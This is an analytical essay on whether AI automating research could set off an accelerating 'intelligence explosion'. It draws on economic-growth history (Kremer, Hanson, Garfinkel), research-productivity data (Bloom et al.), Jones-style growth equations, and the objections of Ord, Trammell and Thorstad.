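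Yudkowsky used the game to argue that human minds combine inefficiently, since the voters had thousands of times as many brain cells as Kasparov and still lost. However, he also thought the team had played far better than its strongest members could have alone, so combining their efforts evidently helped a lot. He later added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions during the game. Yudkowsky admitted that this weakens the evidence substantially, because Kasparov could follow his opponents' thinking without revealing his own.

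Chess is also unusually hard for a crowd. The team had to agree on each move and couldn't try several and keep the one that worked. In research, a hundred people can try a hundred approaches, and only one needs to succeed.

The number of weaker researchers needed to match a stronger one depends on how easily they can recognise progress. Suppose a strong researcher has a 30% chance of finding each step of a proof and a weaker one has a 1% chance. For a one-step proof, 36 weaker researchers working independently do as well as the strong one. For a three-step proof, it takes about 27,000 if nobody can tell whether a step is right until the whole proof is finished. If they can check each step as they go, 36 are enough, because everybody can build on the first success. If the weaker researchers have no chance of finding one of the steps, they can't complete the proof, however many of them there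 are.

Yudkowsky's more useful point is that the World Team's best player couldn't copy their skill into the other voters, or hand a half-finished analysis to a hundred people who would each pursue a different variation. AI systems might do both, so a crowd of them could consist entirely of copies of its best member. We can't infer how well such a crowd would do from a single game in which most of the voters were much weaker than Kasparov.

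### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suggested in March 2026 that minds can't get much more intelligent than the cleverest people. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, quotes him describing intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle something new. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because each improvement matters less once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that clever people fall somewhat short of the limit. He also accepts that machines can have greater speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

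If a person already extracts 80% of what a body of evidence contains, a perfect reasoner could extract only 25% more. But nobody has measured that percentage for people, and it probably varies a lot between tasks. The AI critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance plays a large part in these events and they think people already forecast them nearly as well as possible.

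That is plausible for some predictions, but it doesn't carry over easily to mathematics, where the answers don't depend on chance events in the outside world. An AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, even though they had computers for most of that time. Chollet could attribute the result to speed and memory rather than intelligence. That would preserve his bound but make it much less important, since mathematics advances just as far either way.

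Smith, who had raised a similar possibility a year earlier, makes this argument himself. Even if AI never reasons much better than the best people, companies can run more copies of it by building more data centres, whereas nobody knows how to increase the number of talented humans quickly. He also doubts that tools and teamwork can make up for the limits of human memory, because each person can grasp only so much and has to explain it to others in words. His example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No employee knows the whole process, because each knows different small tricks. An AI system that could follow the whole process at once might learn all of these tricks without being cleverer than any of the employees.

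The Zeiss case is speculation about what AI might do. Speed, memory and copying also have limits, including the supply of compute, but those limits are far above what a brain can manage. Chollet's bound, if it exists, would therefore limit only one of the ways machines could outperform people. Extra copies would still help most with problems that researchers can divide up or check as they go, and faster or more intelligent machines would still need new observations, which reasoning can't replace.

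### Extending the results beyond the human range

The human evidence is most reliable when applied to ability levels within the human range. Running many copies of an AI system as able as an excellent mathematician would raise the average ability of the people and machines doing mathematics, and the Olympiad results suggest that this would matter. The size of the benefit is harder to judge. The Finnish estimate implies that there would be almost three times as many inventors if everyone scored as well as the top tenth do, but it assumes that the extra inventors would all find something new to invent. Some would presumably compete to invent the same things, and journals and universities can't give everyone the citations and jobs that now go to the most able.

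These scales can't measure ability above the human range. The maximum Olympiad score is 42. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so it can show that someone is one in a million but not that one mind is twice as intelligent as another. The gain of 2.6% in publications per Olympiad point therefore doesn't support any definite conclusion about a system that gets every problem right in a minute.

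The benefits of ability show no clear sign of running out near the top of the human range, so a machine somewhat more able than the best researchers would probably make more discoveries than they do. We can only guess whether the same is true of a machine that exceeds the best researchers by as much as they exceed an average person. Comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't help much, because culture accounts for an unknown share of the gap between them.

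## Population, research effort and growth in economic history

Around 10,000 BC, the world had perhaps four million people, and the population was growing at a rate that would double it in about 15,000 years. By 1960 it had reached three billion and was on course to double in 35 years. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that population growth sped up because there were more people to have ideas. His evidence concerns the number of minds rather than how able each one is, so it bears mainly on what would happen if machines added a great many researchers, whether or not they were cleverer than people.

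Kremer starts from the fact that an invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology then improves at twice the percentage rate. He combines this with Thomas Malthus's view that, for most of history, when technology improved, populations grew until incomes fell back to roughly their old level. Since a larger population improves technology faster, and better technology supports more people, the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

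Suppose a population of one million takes 8,000 years to double, and the doubling time halves each time the population doubles. The next doubling takes 4,000 years, the one after that 2,000, and so on. These intervals add up to 16,000 years, by which time the population is infinite, as computing speed is in Solomonoff's toy model. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking.

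The model nevertheless fits most of the past surprisingly well. These are some of the estimates Kremer used:

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
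| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth. Population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results.

A correlation like this could also arise if each invention made the next one easier, so that technology sped up by itself and population merely followed. Kremer rejects this explanation because the effect would have to be very strong to fit the early data. It would have to be so strong that, when technology doubled after the Second World War, it would have started improving eight times as fast, which did not happen.

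### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster. By 1500, just after Columbus, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after losing contact.

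Kremer set his model to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculated what it implied elsewhere:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is about six times too low, though Kremer's assumptions were very crude and he was surprised that the model did so well. He calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would fall into the right order by luck. This assumes that every order would be equally likely if population didn't matter. But a larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate and more kinds of climate, so it might have done better even if the number of inventors made no difference.

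Contact with people elsewhere seems to have mattered as well as the number of people nearby. Britain fell behind after the sea cut it off from the continent around 5500 BC, and immigrants brought farming and later metalworking. This agrees with Henrich's view that what counts is how many people can learn from one another.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer's model implies that growth sped up gradually, whereas Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. He fitted this pattern to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth under farming was therefore about 250 times as fast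 as under hunting, and the underlying industrial rate is about 140 times the farming rate. When he wrote, output was actually doubling about every 15 years, which is 60 times as fast as under farming. He explained the difference by saying that the change to industry was still under way.

If another change of similar size followed, the economy would double every week or two. Hanson thought this could happen within a century, but his method gives very different dates under different assumptions about what the periods have in common. If total output grows by a similar factor in each period, the next change should have come in 1976 or 1996. If instead each period's own part of the economy grows by a similar factor while that part dominates, the next change would come in 2067 or 2075.

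Growth has since been slower than the account predicted. With Hanson's fitted values, the world economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

Both accounts depend on early figures that may be close to worthless. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also tested how the growth rate varied with population in the data up to 1700. On a scale where 0 means a constant growth rate and 1 means a rate that rises in proportion to population, as Kremer proposed, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but not a milder acceleration. Garfinkel concluded that the evidence fits a single change around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long acceleration.

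Much of the dispute depends on how many people were alive in AD 1. In Kremer's table, population grew 2.5-fold between then and 1500. At that rate it would have grown about 450-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, but in the table it grew only 42-fold, so growth must have sped up. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 rather than 170 million, population grew only 1.7-fold by 1500. At that rate it would have grown 30-fold over the earlier period, but it would actually have grown 64-fold, so growth would seem to have slowed rather than sped up.

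The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that errors this large or larger are quite possible, but thought that discarding the doubtful figures removes only one piece of evidence for steady acceleration. Growth certainly sped up between prehistory and today, and it kept speeding up for centuries after 1500, when the data are better. A theory with three separate growth rates also has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong.

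Garfinkel replied that the centuries after 1500 may simply have been part of a slow transition. American crops such as the potato had also just reached the Old World, where they probably allowed a surge in population that had little to do with the number of inventors. He also gives weight to differences in how the economies worked. Nomadic foragers could accumulate very little capital, and farming societies got their energy from muscle, wood and wind.

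A statistical test by David Roodman for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives Garfinkel some support. Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to data on world output since 10,000 BC, then checked how well it predicted each observation from the earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the model's simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high. One high figure could be chance, but three in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth trend.

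So there probably was a jump, though nobody can say whether growth had already been speeding up before it. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the answer matters only somewhat for the future, because a world that has jumped to faster growth before might do so again. Past jumps are a good reason not to treat the past century's growth rate as fixed, but there have been only two, so they don't help much in estimating the chance of another.

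### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Kremer had expected a slowdown like this. Population can't grow arbitrarily fast, so once technology was improving quickly enough, incomes began to rise. Extra money had meant more surviving children when incomes were low, but as incomes rose, parents' time became more valuable and education more important, and people had fewer children. Better technology then made people richer without increasing the population, which broke the feedback loop.

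If discoveries also get harder as technology advances, a constant number of researchers will produce ever slower percentage growth. The economist Charles Jones proposed that in this case technology can improve steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing. A steady rise in that number then gives steady progress without acceleration, which is roughly what rich countries have experienced. In Ord's summary of the idea, earlier technology helped bring about the population growth that later technology depended on.

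AI could change the historical pattern most here, because a richer company can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, whereas richer people don't have more children. If those systems can do the work, extra output would once again lead to extra researchers. The growth equations in the next part show when that would be enough to accelerate growth. History suggests that this loop can be powerful, but in the past it depended on human births and took centuries.

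### How much research steady progress takes

The figure in the opening discussion, that American research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so it includes equipment as well as people. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year and it later takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

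Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020). The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

Crops have improved much more slowly. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have roughly doubled since 1969. Over that time, research effort rose almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat.

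American life expectancy has risen by roughly two years per decade since 1950, while medical research has expanded greatly. For cancer, Bloom and his colleagues divided the years of life saved each year through better survival by the number of published clinical trials. In 1985, the result was more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial. By 2006, it was only a little over one. The figure had risen during the decade before 1985, however, so the decline is not a consistent rule even within one field.

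In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) has slowed by somewhat less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or just over 5% a year.

If research productivity halves every 13 years, it falls at a continuous rate of 5.3% a year (ln 2 ÷ 13). Research effort must grow at the same rate to keep progress steady. With constant effort, a technology that had been improving by 2% a year would be improving by 1% a year after 13 years and 0.5% after 26.

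*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that worldwide research effort was growing by less than 5% a year. If effort grew by 4% a year, progress of 2% a year would slow to about 1.4% over 25 years. This calculation combines a world figure with an American one, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that human research effort is not growing fast enough to prevent a gradual slowdown.

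### What the measure leaves out

Economists mostly accept these figures and disagree mainly about how to interpret them. A review for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, found considerable agreement about the data despite intense debate.

Bloom and his colleagues measure progress as percentage growth. Suppose a team of corn breeders, constant in size, adds two bushels to the yield of an acre every year. That is 2% growth when the yield is 100 bushels but 1% when it reaches 200, so the team's measured productivity has halved even though it still adds two bushels a year. Whether ideas have become "harder to find" therefore depends on whether progress is measured in bushels or percentages. Percentages suit the argument about acceleration, which here means a rising percentage growth rate. But the result doesn't show that researchers have become less useful to consumers.

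Measured research productivity also depends on which technology is studied. Breeding corn to resist a new pest may stop yields from falling, but the measure doesn't count the losses prevented. Long records also tend to come from old fields. If new fields keep opening up, research could become less productive in each field while holding up better overall. Bloom and his colleagues examined individual industries partly to address the opposite concern, that the national decline merely reflected research spreading over more products. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) also questions the older national figures, because the United States might have had some offsetting problem of its own while growth was rising elsewhere. The declines in specific industries make both explanations less convincing. Counting researchers in other rich countries as well gives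 a national decline at least as large.

Fields also differ greatly in how much progress they get from extra research effort, which the usual summary, that ideas are getting harder to find, leaves out. From the early 1970s to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Corn yields doubled once while effort doubled more than four times. Research productivity fell greatly in both fields, but chip research achieved far more for the extra effort. A loop in which better chips helped to design chips would therefore have had far better prospects than one in which better corn helped to breed corn. Whether AI research is more like chip research or corn research is an empirical question that the average for the whole economy can't settle.

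### Better-educated populations

Research effort depends on researchers' skills as well as their number. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries' scores in international mathematics and science tests with their economic growth between 1960 and 2000. Among countries with similar starting incomes and years of schooling, those whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher, a very large gap, grew about two percentage points a year faster. Over 40 years, that would make a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. Years of schooling explained little once the researchers accounted for test scores, so what pupils learned seems to have mattered more than how long they attended school.

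But rich or well-governed countries may simply have better schools, in which case good government could explain both the scores and the growth. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule this out in several ways. For example, they found that immigrants to the United States who had been to school in high-scoring countries earned more, while immigrants from the same countries who had attended American schools did not. This is good evidence that the tests measure skills employers value, but it can't show that those skills caused two extra points of national growth.

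Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye objected in 2017 that many of the tests took place late in the period or after it, so the growth often came before the scores that supposedly caused it. When they compared earlier scores with later growth, the relationship was much weaker. East Asian countries, which had high scores and very rapid growth, also account for part of the original result.

Even if the link between test scores and growth were fully causal, it would mostly reflect poor countries catching up. They can grow quickly by adopting technology that others have already invented, and skilled workers help them do this. Kremer makes the same point about population, arguing that Belgium is richer than the far more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it is better able to use the world's inventions, not because it made more of them. The countries with the best technology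 have nobody to copy, so the test-score results are weak evidence of how fast smarter researchers would advance technology.

### Where the growth came from

Nobody can say precisely how much each cause contributed to growth in the distant past. Population alone clearly doesn't explain the Industrial Revolution. In 1750, China had about 225 million people and Europe 140 million, yet industrialisation began in Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen, whose account Garfinkel retells, attributes this to unusually cheap coal and a trade boom that made English labour expensive, which together made labour-saving machines worth inventing there. Hanson points instead to the way knowledge spread. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. On either account, large numbers of people needed a reason to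 invent and a way to learn from one another before they could make growth much faster.

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones roughly divides the growth in US income per person since the 1950s, about 2% a year, by source. He attributes roughly 0.7 percentage points to a rising share of people working in research and 0.3 to population growth, which also adds researchers. Better education accounts for about 0.5 points. Another 0.3 comes from making better use of people's talents, partly because discrimination kept fewer people out of skilled jobs, and 0.2 from a larger share of the population having work. The 0.7 figure in particular depends on how much Jones assumes extra research raises productivity.

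Jones gives capital no separate credit in this division because it grew roughly in line with output, and he treats that growth as a result of better technology. Counting all investment as a separate cause would give capital much more credit. Institutions are even harder to isolate, since they affect how many people become researchers, what they learn and whether anyone uses their inventions. They probably explain more of the difference between Belgium and Zaire than of the growth at the technological frontier. Jones estimates that additional research effort accounts for about half of the growth at the frontier, although the growth rate did not rise as that effort increased.

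## How a research feedback loop speeds up or fades

Charles Jones's account of steady growth, in which ever more researchers work on ever harder problems, rests on an equation he published in 1995. Economists and AI forecasters now use it to work out what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. *L* is research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.6, only about 1.5 times as fast.

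The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by about 30% for the same number of researchers, so the next doubling takes them about 1.4 times as long.

### When AI systems do the research

In AI research, *A* can stand for algorithmic efficiency. Suppose AI systems already do all the research. If better software halves the compute each of them needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. The workforce is then the company's compute, *C*, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens such efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of *L* gives

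dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a percentage growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If compute stays fixed, only *A* can change this rate. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easier ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, but otherwise they are usually different.)

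The same ratio describes research by people, so economists can try to estimate it from history. Human researchers keep percentage growth steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, in which case technology doubles λ/β times whenever research effort doubles. Figures from Bloom and his colleagues imply an *r* of about 5 for computer chips and about 0.2 for corn. For AI, a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the return to research at about 1, which is at the threshold.

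### Two worked cases

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ is 0.6, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.4, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long. The table compares these cases with a human workforce of constant size under the same assumptions.

| | Length of 10th doubling | Total time for 10 doublings | Total time for 20 doublings |
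|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce, r = 1.2 | 0.54 years | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| AI workforce, r = 0.8 | 1.9 years | 14 years | 42 years |
| Constant human workforce | 23 years | 75 years | about 2,500 years |

When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 15 years, so the equation reaches infinity by then. When *r* is 0.8, progress slows, but far less than it would without the feedback. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take 14 years rather than 75. The first doubling after automation might also take much less than a year, because the AI workforce could be far larger than the human one it replaced. So even with an *r* below 1, progress could be very fast for a while and then fade.

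An *r* barely above 1 would make little practical difference. If λ is 0.51 and β is 0.5, the doublings take about 145 years in total. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) makes the general point that any exponent above 1 in an equation like this produces a singularity, but the singularity comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1.

The value of *r* alone does not determine the pace. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 1.2, but the series takes 29 years rather than 15 because the gap between λ and β is half as large. We can therefore use an estimate of *r* to judge whether growth speeds up under this model, but not how soon anyone would notice.

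The analysis so far assumes that compute stays fixed. If compute keeps growing exponentially, progress doesn't fade even when *r* is below 1. Efficiency growth settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute, which is four times when *r* is 0.8. A company could then improve its software very quickly for years without a self-sustaining acceleration, but progress would start to fade if new chips stopped arriving.

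### How long each pass takes

The equation reaches infinity partly because every improvement in it helps with the next one immediately. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the improved system can do any research. Ord therefore models progress as a series of separate passes round the loop, each with its own generation time. He proves that a singularity requires the gains to add up to infinity while the generation times add up to a finite total.

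Infinitely many passes through the feedback loop can fit into a finite time only if the time per pass shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the passes take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total eventually exceeds any number of years, so only a finite number fit in before any given date. If the first pass takes one year and each later pass takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years, which leaves room for infinitely many passes.

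Larger gains per pass can't produce a singularity if the passes don't get shorter fast enough. In one of Ord's examples, each pass multiplies *A* by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the generation times shrink only as 1/n, where n is the number of the pass. In another, each pass adds only 1/n to *A*, yet there is a singularity because the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

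Acceleration is much easier to get than a singularity. Suppose every pass takes exactly one year and squares the level of technology, which goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Annual growth rises from 100% to 300%, then 1,500%, then 25,500%, but the level is finite on every date. In the smooth equation above, any faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that once passes take time, it becomes normal for growth to be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. So if a company's growth rate rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, that would be evidence of acceleration but not of an approaching singularity.

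In Solomonoff's toy model, growth depends heavily on the minimum time for each pass through the feedback loop. In the version Ord retells, successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, so an unlimited number would fit within four years. If no pass can take less than three months, the first four doublings take three years and nine months, and four more follow each year. By the end of year 10, computing speed has doubled 29 times and is about 500 million times its starting level. If the minimum is six months, there are only 16 doublings, for a gain of about 65,000 times. Continuing to double every two years would give a 32-fold gain over the same period.

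Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a somewhat different pair of equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 c

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and starts at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and *x* is how much computing power a dollar buys. The constant 0.1733 means that *x* doubles every four years while the community stays at its original size, and every two years once machines have doubled the community.

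If one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, *c* becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down before that point, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years in the second case.

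Ord's equations have no β, so they imply that a research community of constant size could keep doubling computing power every four years forever. The history of chips contradicts this, since keeping up Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers. But with an *r* of 5 and no duplicated effort, correcting for this would only make each doubling take 0.57 times as long as the last instead of half as long, and the series would add up to 4.7 years instead of four. The time needed to design chips and build factories for them is a more serious problem for the model than the falling productivity of researchers.

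How short a pass could become depends on the loop. Ord's examples range from decades for replacing the current method of printing the finest chips, to months for redesigning the main stage of a model's training, to seconds for rewriting the software around a model. He expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly, because rewriting the software around a model does little if the model itself never changes.

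A minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but progress could still keep accelerating if each generation brought a larger gain than the last. Ord finds it plausible that the gain per generation would be a roughly constant percentage. Progress would then speed up while people and slow procedures were being removed from the loop, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as it neared some ceiling. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which seems sensible given how much the outcome depends on them.

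### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also assumes that a company can always speed up progress by adding researchers. With λ at 0.6, a workforce a billion times larger would make progress about 250,000 times as fast and finish ten years of research in 21 minutes, which hardly anyone would believe.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work in parallel at any moment. His example is a factory trying to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers it hires, its productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools can raise the limit. For instance, the engineers could test many changes at once if they had an accurate simulator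 of the production line.

AI research has the same problem. Parts of an experiment have to wait for earlier parts to finish, and extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. A million AI researchers would also need a million plans worth pursuing, and they would have to learn from one another's results. Trammell expects a large one-off gain in coordination when machines replace people, because new copies of a model start with the old copies' knowledge and can share code and records without years of training. After that, improving coordination further would itself be a research problem.

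He distinguishes three cases. If the limit rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but still fast enough for progress to accelerate, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

We can put rough numbers on these cases by adding a limit to the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5. Suppose the limit already binds at the start and rises by a fixed percentage with each doubling of efficiency. If the limit doubles each time, the series of doublings still takes 15 years. If it rises by 87%, the series takes about 35 years. If it rises by 78%, growth is steady, and if it rises by less, growth slows. A small shortfall in coordination could therefore undo the acceleration, because λ is only slightly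 larger than β in this example. With a wider gap, the limit would have to lag much further behind to have the same effect.

We can't tell from past growth rates which case applies. Trammell thinks the limit seldom mattered in the past, because a shortage of researchers usually held progress back first. If he is right, an estimate of *r* from those years describes what happens when researchers are scarce, but an automated company might have more researchers than it could use.

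He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each team gets in a fixed time. This would show the team size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much investment can raise that size. The time is fixed because a team that works longer also runs into harder problems, a separate cause of diminishing returns.

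The results might not apply to the largest models, whose training takes far longer and can't be repeated as often. But the experiment seems cheap compared with what AI companies spend on research, and even a rough answer would be better than the current assumption that there is no limit.

Trammell's argument applies to adding workers, but an AI workforce could also improve in other ways. *TasteVal* (2026) examines better judgement about which experiments to run, which would produce more progress from the same experimental compute. AI researchers could also think faster, which would shorten the steps that depend on thought. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff argued that making a single machine *n* times as large would make it much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in far more detail than two people can in words. If so, λ might exceed 1 for some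 kinds of growth. He gave no evidence for this, but the usual assumption that λ is below 1 comes from human teams, and a single large machine might not behave like a team.

Variety among AI models would also help. Trammell notes that copies of today's models tend to share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

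### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad rejects what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is far more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons: the burden of proof, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks that slow growth, physical limits that end it, and the fact that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. These models help show which of the five most damage the hypothesis.

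The argument that ideas get harder to find is the easiest to test, because β already represents it. Thorstad's evidence includes drug research, where American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He points out that using AI researchers doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find, and that even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement.

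Both points are right, but the workforce also keeps growing. When *r* is 1.2 in the example above, twenty doublings of efficiency divide the growth rate by about 1,000 because ideas get harder to find. The same doublings also give the company a million times as many researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by about 4,000 after allowing for duplicated work. Growth ends up about four times as fast as it started. When *r* is 0.8, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by only about 250, so progress slows. Diminishing returns can therefore refute the hypothesis only if they are steep enough, and Thorstad's examples from drugs and farming don't show how steep they are in AI.

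His criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom is more successful. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a scenario in which a machine's intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In that model, the effort going into improving the machine rises in proportion to its intelligence, while each further improvement gets easier. This makes dI/dt proportional to I², where *I* is intelligence. Jones's equation produces the same exponent only if λ exceeds β by 1. If λ is at most 1, that requires that ideas not get harder to find.

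Bostrom supported this by assuming that capacity had doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, while effort stayed about the same. Thorstad points out that effort had risen enormously. Bostrom's timetable therefore has little support, though less generous assumptions could still lead to a slower acceleration.

The bottleneck objection is a more serious problem for Jones's equation, which doesn't account for tasks that machines can't speed up. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such bottlenecks could make an apparent explosion temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's running cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would cut the total only by half. Gains are also limited when a technique is near its natural ceiling, since a process that already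 runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. In both cases, *r* could be above 1 for a while and then fall.

Whether bottlenecks last depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. The economists Jones and Tonetti calibrated a model on past automation and found that growth accelerates very slowly, because output still depends on the tasks that people do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses trends in AI progress instead. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. The two groups disagree largely about whether automation in the coming decades will resemble past automation. AI companies are automating software work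 much faster than past technologies automated most jobs. This supports Davidson and colleagues on software, but it is weaker evidence about factories and laboratories.

Thorstad's discussion of physical limits is mostly about hardware. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, chips overheat and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are good objections to Solomonoff's model, which depends on ever cheaper computing, but they are much weaker against a loop that improves software on a fixed stock of chips. Software efficiency must also have a limit, but that limit stops growth only when software gets close to it. If the most efficient possible software is a million times better than today's, there is room for about twenty doublings, and we don't know whether the number of doublings left is closer to five or fifty.

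He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in performance, citing a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

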